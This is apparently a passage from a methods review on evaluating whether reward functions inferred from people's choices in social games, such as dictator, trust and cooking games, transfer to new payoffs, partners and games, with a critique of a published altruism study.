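The table orders the tests roughly by how far they take the reward from the data.

| What is new | What a pass shows | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions held out from the same game | The model describes how these players behave in this game and has not just fitted noise | Whether it contains a preference, since a clone can also pass |
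| Payoffs | The reward responds to the amounts at stake | Whether it depends on the old partners' habits |
| Partners | The reward works when other people respond differently | Whether it depends on the old rules or layout |
| Layout or dynamics | The reward is attached to results and not to particular moves or places | Whether the same preference applies in other kinds of game |
| The game itself | The preference predicts choices under different rules | Games unlike either of the two |

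The order can change with the game, because a new recipient may hardly matter in an anonymous dictator game, while a new partner in a cooking game can change almost everything a chef does.

Predicting held-out decisions is the weakest test of a learned reward, and changing the payoffs on every trial is an easy way to improve it. In an experiment by Stanley and colleagues, participants watched another player's choices and then predicted that player's next choice under different payoffs, so remembering the earlier choices was not enough to succeed. Researchers can test a learned reward the same way.

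The best evidence that testing on new payoffs reveals memorisation comes from lotteries rather than social games. In *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022) collected data from 44 groups of participants who had stated the guaranteed sum they valued as much as a given lottery. They compared cumulative prospect theory, a four-parameter economic formula, with a random forest, a flexible method that averages many decision trees. When they trained and tested both on the same group, the formula's error was on average 6% larger than the forest's.

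They then trained each method on one group and tested it on another, dividing its error by the lowest error that any of their methods achieved when fitted directly to the second group. In the worst 5% of cases, the formula's error was at least 2.62 times this benchmark, and the forest's was at least 6.42 times. But among 30 groups that had valued almost exactly the same 27 lotteries, the two methods' raw errors covered nearly the same range, so the forest's larger errors came from new lotteries rather than new people.

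In their example, someone values an even chance of 10 or nothing at 3. A formula with the right amount of risk aversion fits this answer, and so does a decision tree that predicts 3 for every lottery. For a new lottery that pays 20 with a probability of 10% and otherwise pays 10, the formula predicts 10.8, but the tree still predicts 3. A researcher who tests a social reward only on new people playing the old game could therefore miss memorisation. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) cautions that more studies are needed to establish how widely the advantage of economic formulas holds.

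Tests in a different game are rarer. *General Social Agents* (2025) tuned language-model agents on some of Charness and Rabin's two-player games, checked them on others, and then used them to predict human choices in newly designed three-player games.

### Splitting the data without leaks

The usual way to hold out data is to divide all the decisions at random into a training set and a test set. This makes the test too easy when the same person is in both, because a model can predict that person's choices without using the payoffs. Suppose half the players give 90% of the time and the other half give 10% of the time. A model that records only each player's past rate will score an average log-likelihood of −0.33 per decision on held-out choices by the same players. For a new player it can only predict a 50% chance of giving, which scores −0.69.

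Information can also leak between the training and test sets through groups and states. Members of a public goods group react to one another, so three members' contributions in the training set are a good guide to the fourth's in the test set. In a recording of a kitchen, each moment is almost identical to the next, so if a random split puts neighbouring moments in different sets, a lookup table can predict the test moments from their neighbours.

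The remedy is to hold out whatever the researcher claims is new:

- To test on new people, keep all of a person's choices on one side. If participants interacted, keep the whole group or session together.
- To test on new partners, hold out every play involving those partners, including their plays with other people.
- To test on a new layout or game, hold out everything anyone did there, along with near-copies such as the same payoffs in another currency.

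To test whether one person's reward carries over to a new game, the researcher fits it to that person's choices in the old game and scores it on their choices in the new one. The researcher must also leave other players' choices in the new game out of the fit, because they reveal what people tend to do there.

A researcher who tries ten formulas and reports the one that best predicts the new game has also leaked information, by using the new game's results to choose the formula. Choosing the formula fairly requires a third game. Tuning settings on the old game can also hurt transfer. Andrews and colleagues found that their flexible methods transferred worse when tuned on held-out data from the training group than with default settings. Language models may have been trained on the published results of the test game, which is one reason to invent new games, as in *General Social Agents*.

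The number of new games matters as well as the number of players, because even a thousand people playing one new game provide only one example of transfer. Andrews and colleagues give a formula for how reliably past transfer errors predict the next one, assuming that the games are interchangeable draws from the same population. If a researcher has data from n games, trains on one at a time and tests on each of the others, the error in a further game will fall between the smallest and largest errors so far with a probability of at least (n − 3)/(n + 1). This guaranteed minimum is zero with three games, 64% with ten and 80% with 19.

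### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A researcher fits several models in one game and uses them to predict choices between two options in another game. The scores are average log-likelihoods per decision, so higher (less negative) is better.

| Model | Old game, held-out decisions | New game | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | −0.69 | −0.69 | 0% |
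| Reward with shuffled features | −0.69 | −0.70 | −4% |
| Group's average rate | −0.66 | −0.67 | 8% |
| Payoff maximiser with softmax errors | −0.63 | −0.64 | 21% |
| Behavioural clone that memorises | −0.44 | −0.80 | −46% |
| Learned reward | −0.50 | −0.55 | 58% |
| Model fitted to the new game (ceiling) | not applicable | −0.45 | 100% |

Chance scores −0.69 because that is the logarithm of one half. The learned reward's share of the possible gain is

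(−0.55 + 0.69) / (−0.45 + 0.69) = 0.14 / 0.24 ≈ 58%

Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues call this kind of ratio completeness in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019). A raw score is hard to judge without it, because people facing identical options choose differently, so no model can predict every choice. Even the ceiling here gives a typical choice a probability of only 0.64. In the data Fudenberg and colleagues used, cumulative prospect theory still had a sizeable prediction error but was 95% complete, so a better model using the same features could improve the predictions only slightly. For how people make up random sequences, the best model they tested was only 24% complete.

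The memorising clone looks like the best model when tested only on the old game. In the new game it does worse than chance, because it gives high probabilities to choices people no longer make. If it gives a choice a probability of 10% and the player makes that choice, the decision scores ln(0.1), or about −2.3.

Each of the other comparisons rules out a simpler explanation. If the learned reward predicts better than the payoff maximiser, that shows that concern for others helps the prediction. If it also predicts better than the group's average rate, that shows that it distinguishes between people or between decisions. To make the shuffled reward, the researcher mixes up which payoffs go with which choices in the training data and refits the same formula. If the shuffled reward still predicts well, that suggests a data leak, or that the predictions don't depend on the payoffs.

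Fudenberg and colleagues estimate the ceiling on predictive accuracy with a lookup table, which stores the best prediction for each situation in the training data. This works only if there are many choices per situation. The researcher should score the table on choices that were not used to fit it. Otherwise the ceiling will be too high and the learned reward will look worse than it is. The ceiling also depends on the features, since a table with separate entries for each person can predict more accurately than one that pools everybody.

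The 58% also needs a margin of error, calculated from each player's average gain over chance because one person's decisions resemble each other. If there were 100 players and their averages had a standard deviation of 0.20, the standard error would be 0.02. The 95% interval for the gain of 0.14 would then be about 0.10 to 0.18, or 42% to 75% of the possible gain. This interval doesn't account for any error in the ceiling.

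If several rewards are plausible given the old data, the researcher should average their predictions, weighting each by its reward's posterior probability, and score that average. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) points out that scoring only a theory's best-fitting version ignores everything else the theory allows. A researcher who picked whichever plausible reward did best in the new game would make the same mistake.

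### Individuals, averages and directions

A model can predict a group's average behavior accurately but still predict individuals poorly. If half the players give in the new game, a model that assigns every player a 50% chance of giving gets the average exactly right but does no better than chance at predicting who gives. An accurate average may be enough for someone setting a policy for a whole population, but it would not be enough for a clinician or for an AI partner that has to adapt to one person.

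Predicting only the direction of a change is a weaker result than also predicting its size. Suppose a learned reward predicts that giving will fall from 60% to 50% when it becomes more expensive, and giving actually falls to 20%. The direction is correct, but the prediction misses three quarters of the change. A coin toss would get the direction right half the time, so one correct direction is almost no evidence. Five correct directions out of five would happen by chance about 3% of the time, if the comparisons are independent.

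Calibration measures how well predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about 80% of the choices given an 80% chance should occur. The researcher can also plot observed results against predicted ones, where a slope of 1 means that predicted differences are the right size on average. *GENSTRAT* reports a slope of 0.81 for predictions in individual games, with an interval from 0.38 to 1.21, so the sizes are much less certain than the near-perfect ranking suggests. A model can also be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing between people, as was the model that predicted 50% for everybody.

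### Regret and distances between rewards

Regret is how much true reward a player loses by following the learned reward instead of the true one. It helps in deciding whether an AI partner is good enough, but it can hide errors in the learned reward. In the sepsis simulator used by Hao and colleagues, their coupled method cut the squared error in the estimated values of states from 83.4 to 6.7, yet regret fell only from 0.171 to 0.168. Another version had more than three times the reward error of the ordinary approach (18.6 against 5.6) but slightly lower regret, because the errors in its reward had little effect on which treatments it chose.

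Two distances compare rewards directly, without planning. Gleave and colleagues proposed EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). It first puts each reward into a standard form:

standard R(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

The capital letters inside the brackets stand for states and actions drawn at random. Adding a potential to the reward changes the first term and the average by opposite amounts, so potential shaping cancels out. EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards over a chosen set of moves. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposites.

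The measured distance depends on which moves the collection covers. Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage that matched the true one except for a large bonus at a place agents rarely went. Its distance from the true reward was only 0.017 when measured on moves from random exploration, but 0.397 on a mixture of random and expert moves. Agents trained on Mirage scored −30.4 in the maze, as badly as those trained on the AIRL rewards. EPIC can also cover too many moves, because its standard form includes ones that never happen. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, object that a learned reward's values for such moves can be inaccurate, because nothing in its training data constrained them.

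A small EPIC distance limits regret, even under new dynamics, but the limit can be too loose to be useful. It includes a coverage factor that, when every move is weighted equally, can be as large as the number of states squared times the number of actions. For one chef in the simulated kitchen with 3,420 states, that is about 58 million.

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) introduced a family of distances that also ignore differences between rewards that have no effect under particular dynamics. A STARC distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies the same way in that environment, and it gives upper and lower bounds on the worst possible regret. Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random tasks, one STARC distance correlated with regret at 0.856, compared with 0.778 for EPIC.

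STARC distance depends on the dynamics, so the researcher has to compute it with those of the new situation. In the earlier button game, the outcome reward and the button reward rank policies identically before the swap, so their distance is zero. After the swap they rank policies in opposite orders, and the distance is at its maximum. A researcher who used only the old game's dynamics would miss the failure that the test is meant to find.

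STARC estimates can also be far off in large environments. In a simulated robot-arm task, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of 0.90 between two equivalent rewards, whose true distance is 0, though the estimates still ranked the rewards correctly. Skalse and colleagues leave games with several players to future work. Treating the other players as part of the environment's dynamics would give a distance that applies only to those players.

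Regret, EPIC and STARC all need a true reward, which only a simulation provides. Gleave and colleagues suggest substituting a reward learned from a much larger set of human data. In studies of people, the main test should still be how well the learned reward predicts their choices.

### Finding the cause of a failure

A learned reward may predict badly in a new game because the program that uses it to predict behaviour planned poorly. This is the first explanation to test, because the check needs no new participants. The researcher calculates how much of the learned reward the players' actual behaviour earns in the new layout. If it earns more than the planned behaviour, the program has missed a better plan, and the bad prediction is weak evidence about the reward.

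It also helps to plan again from other random starts and for longer, because if better planning makes behaviour worse, the reward is at fault. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) reports such a check on corrected rewards. Policies retrained from new starts did almost as well as possible in three simulated tasks, but in one of them, glucose monitoring, performance deteriorated when training continued much longer.

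A correct reward function can still predict the wrong choice if the model is wrong about what players believe. For example, if investors expect trustees to return less than the model assumes, the model will predict transfers that are too large. Using the investors' stated expectations instead should correct this. If it doesn't, the researcher can remove the partner's decision from the game and see whether the error remains.

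The next check is to refit the same formula to the new game. Andrews and colleagues call the ratio of the transferred model's error to the refitted model's error "transfer deterioration". In the invented example, the transferred reward scored −0.55 and the ceiling was −0.45. If refitting raises the score to −0.46, the formula is adequate but the old weights were wrong for the new game. If it only raises the score to −0.54, the formula probably lacks a feature. The researcher can then check whether the errors follow a pattern, such as occurring mostly when the player is behind.

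A researcher can test a neural reward by changing one feature of a situation at a time and seeing how the output changes. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (*Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, 2020) did this in simple grid worlds, where a learned reward closely matched the true one on familiar moves. Adding a second goal distorted the learned reward's output, yet the agent still behaved well. In another altered world, the learned reward would have sent the agent to an object that destroyed the goal. A neural reward can therefore pass one test by luck, so the researcher should try several changes before trusting it.

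If the assumptions about planning, beliefs and features are all correct, the remaining explanation is that the researcher inferred the wrong preference, such as a dislike of inequality when the player was repaying trust. The researcher can fit a reward that includes both motives to the old and new games together and see whether one set of weights explains the choices in both games. If none does, the players may have valued different things in each.

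## Finding out whether the players' own preferences carry over between games

If a person cares about a partner's payoff in one game but not in another, a reward function learned from the first game will fail to predict their choices in the second, even if the researcher inferred it perfectly. Researchers need to know how consistent people's preferences are before they blame the learning method. They can find out by having the same people play several games.

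How consistently people behave between games limits how well anyone can predict individuals. Suppose researchers measured each person's altruism exactly in two games and found a correlation of 0.5. The best straight-line forecast from the first game would explain 25% (the square of 0.5) of the variance between people in the second, so a learned reward that explained 20% would be close to the limit.

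The limit does not apply to group averages, which a reward can predict even if it is wrong about most individuals.

### Right about the group, wrong about the person

Blanco, Engelmann and Normann (2010), in *A within-subject analysis of other-regarding preferences*, tested Fehr and Schmidt's inequity-aversion formula on groups and individuals. Seventy-two people played four games without learning any results until the end, when one game drawn at random determined their pay. Eleven gave answers that did not yield a unique estimate of α or β, which left 61.

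The parameters α and β came from two of the decisions. The lowest offer a person would accept in an ultimatum game gave α, the dislike of having less than the other player. For β, the dislike of having more, participants made 21 choices. In each, they could keep £20 and leave the other player nothing, or choose an equal split, which ranged from nothing each to £20 each. Someone who first preferred the equal split at £12 each would have been indifferent at about £11.50, which gives a β of 1 − 11.5/20, or about 0.43.

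Blanco and colleagues then used α and β to predict the same people's offers in the ultimatum game, their contributions to a two-person public goods game, and their choices in both roles of a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first. For example, a person with β below 0.3 should contribute nothing to the public good and defect against a first player who has cooperated.

| Decision | Predicted to make it | Made it | Rate among those predicted to | Rate among the rest |
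|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer half in the ultimatum game | 33 | 29 | 18 of 33 | 11 of 26 |
| Contribute nothing to the common pot | 20 | 17 | 7 of 20 | 10 of 41 |
| Defect after the first player cooperates | 20 | 38 | 16 of 20 | 22 of 41 |
| Cooperate as the first player | 30 | 21 | 10 of 30 | 11 of 31 |

For three of the four decisions, the number of people who made each choice did not differ significantly from the formula's prediction, but knowing a person's α or β hardly helped to predict what that person did. For example, the people who the formula predicted would cooperate as first players did so no more often than everyone else. The formula was badly wrong about how many people would defect after the other player cooperated, though people with a low β did defect more often (80% against 54%, p = 0.055).

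With only 61 people, neither the successes nor the failures are conclusive. A prediction of 30 cooperators passed, although only 21 people cooperated, because the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.142). The rates of offering half differ by 12 percentage points, with a standard error of 13, so β could still be usefully related to offers in a way this experiment was too small to detect. The predictions for offers, contributions and first moves also depend on what players expect from each other, which the experiment did not measure.

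Fitting a single pair of weights to the whole group hides inconsistencies in individual players' preferences between games. When Blanco and colleagues did this, they got an α of 0.91 and a β of 0.38. Both were clearly above zero and close to the averages that Fehr and Schmidt had assumed (0.85 and 0.315), so a researcher who had only this fit would have reported a success.

The participants' behaviour did carry over between games, but in a way that α and β did not describe. Nine of them offered half in the ultimatum game, cooperated in both roles of the prisoner's dilemma and contributed at least half their money to the common pot. Another eleven did none of these things. Given how common each choice was, we would expect only about eight people in these two groups combined if the four decisions were unrelated, but there were 20. The nine cooperators tended to have a higher β, as the formula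 predicts. But the formula also predicts that people who cooperate first have a low α, and theirs was, if anything, higher than average. Blanco and colleagues suggest that these people followed a norm of cooperating and demanding cooperation in return.

### Tendencies that do carry over

Larger samples support a general tendency to cooperate. Peysakhovich, Nowak and Rand (2014) collected decisions from more than 1,400 people in several games where helping others costs money, and in others where players could pay to punish. People who were generous in one cooperation game tended to be generous in the others. Cooperative decisions made an average of 124 days apart were correlated about as strongly as decisions in different games. McAuliffe (2018) describes the factor analysis of these decisions, which looks for a few underlying tendencies behind many correlated measurements. Decisions in the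 cooperation games reflected one tendency and those in the punishment games another.

Peysakhovich and colleagues called the first tendency the "cooperative phenotype". Cooperation was also stable across settings and over time in a sample of more than 7,000 people from Norway, Sweden, Austria and the United States. This is good evidence that players have stable preferences that a learned reward function could capture. It is also a reason not to use a single altruism weight to predict both generosity and punishment.

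A general tendency is much less specific than a reward function. Someone who gives more than most people in one game will probably give more than most in another, but the tendency does not predict how much they will give in either. Peysakhovich and colleagues cautioned that the cooperation games are not interchangeable.

Bruhin and colleagues came closer to testing a reward function by using fitted preferences to predict specific choices in new games. Their Zurich students fell into three types: strong altruists, moderate altruists and a small group who would pay to take money from someone richer. When the students repeated the same choices three months later, 121 of 160 (76%) were classified as the same type, compared with about 42% expected from random assignment with the same proportions. The small group was the least stable, and only 56.5% of its members at the second session had been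 in it at the first.

Bruhin and colleagues then tested the types in ten trust games, which the students played in the second session. If the investor trusted, the trustee could keep 1,200 points and leave the investor with nothing, or give up some points so that the investor got 900. The cost to the trustee rose from 0 to 900 points over the ten games. A moderate altruist who would pay 15 cents to give someone a dollar should repay trust only when giving the investor 900 points costs 135 points or less.

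Age, gender, personality and similar measures explained 5.9% of the variation in whether trustees repaid trust. Adding the predictions from the three types raised this to 34.9%, and adding each person's own estimated preferences raised it only to 37.4%. But the improvement from 5.9% overstates how well the types distinguish between people, because the preference model could also explain variation between the ten games. The personal measures could not, since a person's age, for example, stays the same when the cost of repaying trust goes up. A fairer comparison would include that cost in the model based on personal measures as well.

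The predicted differences were also too large. When the predicted probability of repaying trust rose by 10 percentage points, the actual rate rose by only about 6. The moderate altruists and the small group both repaid trust more often than their preferences implied. The small group should never have paid to do so, except by mistake, but it repaid trust about as often as the moderate altruists.

In two further games, students could give up 10, 20 or 30 points to raise or lower another player's payoff by ten times as much, depending on what that player had done. Including the students' types again raised the explained variation, from 3.5% to 26.7%. As predicted, strong altruists rewarded the most and the small group punished the most. But both types of altruist also punished players who had been unkind, although they were predicted to punish no one. One such unkind choice was taking 900 points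 and leaving the student 300 when both could have had 600.

So the students' concern for how money was divided carried over fairly well, but their responses to kindness and unkindness did not. Positive reciprocity also weakened significantly between the two sessions. Bruhin and colleagues think this may be because some actions are more obviously kind or unkind than others. If so, a reward function would need to include how kind an action seems to the player, which the payoffs alone may not determine.

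### Why the same person can look inconsistent

Some of the inconsistency is measurement noise. If half of the variation in each of two measurements is random, a true correlation of 0.7 between the underlying preferences will appear as 0.35. Researchers can estimate the noise by having people play the same game twice. Blanco and colleagues did not do this, so we can't tell from their data how much noise weakened the correlations between games. Bruhin and colleagues estimated preferences from 117 choices per session, which is one reason their predictions for individuals may have been better. In Peysakhovich and colleagues' data, changing the game weakened the correlations about as much as waiting four months did, which suggests that the change of game was not the only problem.

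Beliefs are another explanation, because people who want the same thing in two games may expect different behaviour from their partners. A player who moves last does not have to guess what the partner will do. Everyone whose behaviour Bruhin and colleagues predicted moved last, as did the second players in Blanco and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, the one decision where β helped to predict individual behaviour. β did not help to predict ultimatum offers or contributions, where players had to act before knowing what others would do. We would expect this pattern if preferences were more stable than beliefs, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to prove it.

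Beliefs also explain a result that the inequity-aversion formula cannot. In Blanco and colleagues' data, people who cooperated as second players were more likely to cooperate as first players (a correlation of 0.43), whereas the formula predicts no link or even a negative one. People who would return cooperation themselves may expect others to do the same, which makes it seem safer to cooperate first. In a later experiment, Blanco and colleagues asked players about their expectations and found that these accounted for most of the link.

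The clearest way to separate beliefs from preferences is to change only the name of the game. In *The Name of the Game*, Liberman, Samuels and Ross (2004) had Stanford students play a repeated prisoner's dilemma called either the "Community Game" or the "Wall Street Game". About two thirds cooperated in the first round of the "Community Game", compared with about one third in the "Wall Street Game". The students' reputations among people who knew them did not predict who would cooperate.

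A reward function based only on payoffs gives every outcome the same value under both names. It can still explain the difference if the name changes what players expect their partners to do. In the prisoner's dilemma that Blanco and colleagues used, players get £14 each if both cooperate and £10 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets £17 and the other gets £7. For a player with α = 0.2 and β = 0.6, cooperating is worth 3 more than defecting if the partner cooperates, and 5 less if the partner defects. This player should cooperate if the partner is more than 62.5% likely to do so. A name that raises the expected chance from 50% to 70% would make this player switch from defecting to cooperating, even though the reward function stays the same.

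*Social framing effects* (Ellingsen and colleagues, 2012) tested this explanation. Players cooperated more in a "Community Game" than in a "Stock Market Game" when they chose simultaneously, but the difference disappeared when they chose one after the other, or when only one of them had a choice. Dreber and colleagues (2013) found no effect of such names in three large experiments with dictator games, where the dictator doesn't need to guess what anyone else will do. Together these results strongly suggest that the names mainly change players' beliefs about what others will do.

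How much people give can also depend on what other options they have. In Bardsley's (2008) dictator games, people were less willing to give when they could also take money from the recipient. Beliefs about the recipient's behaviour cannot explain this, because the recipient does nothing. A reward based on final payoffs cannot explain it either, because adding the option to take does not change how much anyone ends up with if the dictator gives £1 or keeps everything. One explanation is that the new option changes the norm, so that giving nothing looks restrained rather than mean.

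A more radical explanation is that people have no stable social preferences and work out what to do from the details of each situation. Blanco and colleagues think that choosing between this explanation and one with many specific motives may be a matter of taste. If someone is generous in one game and selfish in another, a researcher can say that the person's altruism is unstable or that altruism was never a single thing. However, the explanations lead to different predictions once the researcher has measured noise, beliefs and norms. If people have several stable motives, a formula that includes them should predict what people do in the next game. If the formula keeps failing in new games and needs a new term each time, it is only recording what people did in each situation. The stability of Bruhin and colleagues' types and the correlations between cooperation games are evidence against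 a complete absence of stable preferences.

This means a learned reward will transfer more easily between games that raise the same concerns. Blanco and colleagues expect predictions to be reliable only within such a class of games, and point out that it is hard to know in advance which games belong to it. A researcher could check whether two games belong to the same class by having a separate group of people play both before testing any learned reward.

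### From the laboratory to everyday behaviour

*On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games* (Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez, 2015) compared people's choices in games with their everyday behaviour. Participants came to the laboratory on three days of the same week. On the first day, they said how often they had done each of 20 helpful things, such as carrying a stranger's belongings or giving to charity. On the second, they played dictator, ultimatum, trust and public goods games for real money. On the third, they did an unrelated task, and on their way out they met one of five staged situations in which they could help someone or give money.

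None of the games explained either the staged or the self-reported behaviour to a significant extent. Of the earlier studies that Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez classify, which compared the same people's behaviour in games and in the field, seven found a significant link, five found none and fourteen had mixed results. Most of these studies looked at one game and one kind of field behaviour, and those that found a link were probably more likely to be published. The wider comparison is therefore more convincing than a count of the earlier successes.

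Noise could still explain part of the failure, because each participant met only one staged situation. If half of a population helps 70% of the time and the other half helps 30% of the time, even a perfect measure of each person's helpfulness would correlate at only 0.4 with whether they help on a single occasion. The games also failed to explain a self-reported list of 20 past behaviours, which should be less noisy, but people may misremember or exaggerate their own kindness.

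It is also unclear which everyday behaviour a game should predict. Navarro-Martinez and Pirla (2025), in *Searching for the external validity of social preference games*, point out that researchers can explain almost any result afterwards. They can say that a game was never meant to predict a behaviour it failed to predict, and they can easily find a resemblance to one it did predict. Previous studies had linked the games to behaviour as varied as catching shrimps, drinking beer and registering library books.

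Navarro-Martinez and Pirla tried to establish what researchers expect the games to predict. Of the 52 papers they reviewed from leading economics journals, 34 named at least one real-world setting. Social and household interactions were the most common category (32% of the 34 papers), followed by political and social issues (26%). Charity appeared in 21%, but never in connection with trust or ultimatum games. They also surveyed experimental economists, whose answers pointed to similar settings. These results don't show whether the specialists' expectations are right, but choosing a setting from such a list before collecting data would prevent researchers from picking whichever comparison happened to work.

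Until studies of this kind succeed, researchers should not treat a reward learned from laboratory games as a measure of how kind someone is in general. Even if the reward fails to predict behavior outside the laboratory, it could still help predict behavior in similar games, where the evidence is better.

### Predicting choices without a social reward

If preferences depend so much on the situation, it may be easier to predict behaviour directly. Binz and colleagues (2025) did this in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They built a model called Centaur by further training Meta's Llama 3.1 language model on descriptions of psychology experiments and the choices people made in them. The data covered 160 experiments, more than 60,000 participants and over 10 million choices. Centaur uses the instructions and a participant's choices so far to estimate the probability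 of each option the participant could choose next.

Binz and colleagues first tested Centaur on participants whose data they had left out of training. It predicted their choices better than specialised psychological models in almost every experiment. They then made the tests harder by changing the story around a familiar task, adding a third option to a task that had offered two, and using logical reasoning problems, which were not in the training data. Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the original Llama model. It also did well in further tests on new kinds of task, including economic games.

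Liu and Ding (2025) question what these successes show. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, they removed the task instructions or replaced them with an order to choose a particular answer every time. Centaur often still predicted what people had done under the original instructions. This suggests that it sometimes relies on patterns in the sequence of choices and makes little use of the instructions. Such patterns would be a poor guide to people's choices if the payoffs suddenly changed.

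*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova et al., 2025) found that when Centaur generates whole sequences of choices by itself, they differ systematically from human behaviour. When Centaur predicts one choice at a time, it is given the person's actual earlier choices before each prediction, so its errors cannot build up. Someone forecasting a ten-round trust game before it starts does not have those choices.

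Like a behavioural clone, Centaur could predict what a trustee will return without indicating why. That may be enough for forecasting, but not for an AI partner meant to help the trustee. Centaur is still useful as a benchmark, because if it predicts behaviour in a new game much better than a learned reward does, people's behaviour has regularities that the reward misses.

### Language models as players

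Researchers can also treat a language model as the player and infer a reward from its choices. Mei and colleagues (2024), in *A Turing test of whether AI chatbots are behaviorally similar to humans*, had versions of ChatGPT play games including the dictator, trust and ultimatum games. The chatbots chose roughly as if they were maximising the average of their own payoff and their partner's, which corresponds to an altruism weight of about 1. But their choices changed when the researchers described the same game differently, so that weight may apply only to a particular wording.

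Lorè and Heydari (2024) varied the payoffs and, separately, the social setting, presenting the same game as, for example, a conversation between friends or a business meeting. GPT-3.5's choices depended heavily on the setting and showed little strategic reasoning about the payoffs. GPT-4 and Llama 2 responded to both the setting and the payoffs. A reward function fitted to GPT-3.5's choices in one setting would therefore have predicted its choices in another poorly, even with identical payoffs.

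Akata and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, paired GPT-4 with different partners. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4 never cooperated again after its partner defected once. In a game where the fair solution is for players to take turns getting their preferred outcome, it failed to adapt to a partner who alternated. It coordinated better when the researchers asked it to predict the partner's next move before choosing. This suggests that the failure came at least partly from how the model used its predictions. A researcher who fitted only a reward function could have mistaken this failure for selfishness.

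All of these models date from 2023 or earlier, so the estimates do not describe current systems. The experimental designs are still useful, and in some ways they work better on language models than on people. A researcher can restart a model for every game, so it cannot remember earlier rounds or try to appear consistent with them. The researcher can also repeat a question hundreds of times to average out random variation, which then cannot explain why choices still change with the wording. But it is even more important to use new payoffs and unfamiliar games with language models than with people, because a model may have been trained on the published results of the standard games.

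In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) chose the reward themselves rather than learning it. They trained a small Google Gemma 2 model on a repeated prisoner's dilemma. One reward penalised the model for defecting against a partner who had just cooperated, and another was the sum of both players' payoffs. Some of the resulting strategies carried over to other two-player games with different payoffs. Training on a moral reward could also make a model abandon a selfish strategy it had learned earlier.

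Since the reward is known, a researcher can calculate which actions maximise it in each new game and compare them with the model's choices. In the prisoner's dilemma, the total payoff is highest when both players cooperate, so a model trained to maximise the total might learn only to choose the cooperative action. A game where the total is highest when the players choose different actions would test this. If the model fails there, it has learned a habit that does not maximise the reward, but the failure cannot come from inferring the wrong reward, because the researcher chose it. Success in these tests is evidence that behaviour trained on a chosen reward can generalise, but it does not show whether a reward inferred from people's choices would do the same.

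## Judging a published result: altruism learned from a cooking game

In a December 2025 *PLOS ONE* study, Oliveira and colleagues claim that a reward learned from people playing a cooking game can carry a group's altruism over to new kitchens, and even to decisions about money. The study used 300 real people, whereas the multi-agent methods described earlier were tried on simulated chefs. Its finding about the participants' behavior is fairly solid, but its claim about transfer is much weaker than it sounds, because nobody played in the new kitchens or made the decisions about money.

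### What people did in the kitchen

The game uses the kitchen from the first section, where one chef has onions close to the stove and can leave some on a bridge for a chef who has to walk further. Each participant played three 60-second rounds, with the easy side in the first and third and the hard side in the second. In the second round, the program playing the other chef was randomly assigned either to leave onions for them or never to do so.

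All the participants lived in the United States; 190 identified as White and 110 as Latino. The researchers expected the Latino participants to share more, because earlier research describes Latino Americans as more concerned, on average, with the welfare of the group. In the first round, Latino participants shared 0.24 onions for every soup they delivered (standard deviation 0.28), and White participants shared 0.14 (standard deviation 0.21).

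The difference is statistically significant (F = 11.81, p < 0.001), and these figures imply a 95% interval for the gap of roughly 0.04 to 0.16. But the gap is small compared with the differences within each group. The F statistic implies that group membership explains about 4% of the variance in sharing, so knowing someone's group would reduce the typical error in predicting their sharing by only about 2%. In both groups the standard deviation is larger than the average. Since sharing can't be negative, many people must have shared little or nothing while a few shared a lot.

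The comparison is complicated by gender, because men shared more than women and made up 48% of the Latino group but only 22% of the White group. The paper's appendix lists the gender effect as "about 10%" and also as twice the difference between the cultural groups, without giving units. If men shared 0.10 more onions per soup than women, the imbalance would account for about 0.03 of the 0.10 gap. If they shared 0.20 more, it would account for about 0.05. Oliveira and colleagues report that the Latino participants still shared significantly more overall. However, they don't describe adjusting for gender in the data from which they learned the rewards, so the "Latino" reward may partly reflect the higher proportion of men.

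One minute with a helpful partner affected sharing about as much as group membership did. Participants who received onions in the second round roughly doubled their sharing between the first round and the third (F = 26.89, p < 0.0001). Those who received none hardly changed (F = 0.61, p = 0.44). The paper tests these two halves of the participants separately, but their results are far enough apart that the difference is probably real.

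This is hard to explain with a reward learned only from the first round. Helped participants may have been repaying a kindness, following a norm they had just seen, or using a bridge whose purpose they now understood, and a fixed value on the other chef's onions represents none of these. Also, by the third round, the difference between Latino and White participants was no longer statistically significant.

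### From onion trips to rewards

The researchers cut the first round into short traces. Each trace starts when the participant picks up an onion and ends when they put it in their own pot or on the bridge. This gave 2,958 traces, of which 476 (16%) ended with sharing. They then made four datasets: all traces from Latino participants, all traces from White participants, all sharing traces and all non-sharing traces. They used the last two to produce a "fully altruistic" and a "non-altruistic" agent for comparison.

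They learned one reward from each dataset with maximum-entropy deep inverse reinforcement learning. "Maximum entropy" here means the softmax rule applied to whole paths, so a path becomes exponentially more likely as its total reward rises. "Deep" means that a neural network computes the reward. Training repeats a loop:

1. Start with a network that gives arbitrary rewards.
2. Train a simulated chef to collect as much of the current reward as possible.
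3. Compare how often this chef and the human players visit each state.
4. Raise the reward for states that people visit more often than the chef does, lower it for states they visit less often, and return to step 2.

If people leave 16% of their onions on the bridge and the simulated chef leaves 5%, the next version of the network will give more reward for an onion on the bridge. Training is therefore designed to produce a good match with people in the original kitchen. Oliveira and colleagues accept that copying each group's behaviour would also produce agents with that group's average behaviour.

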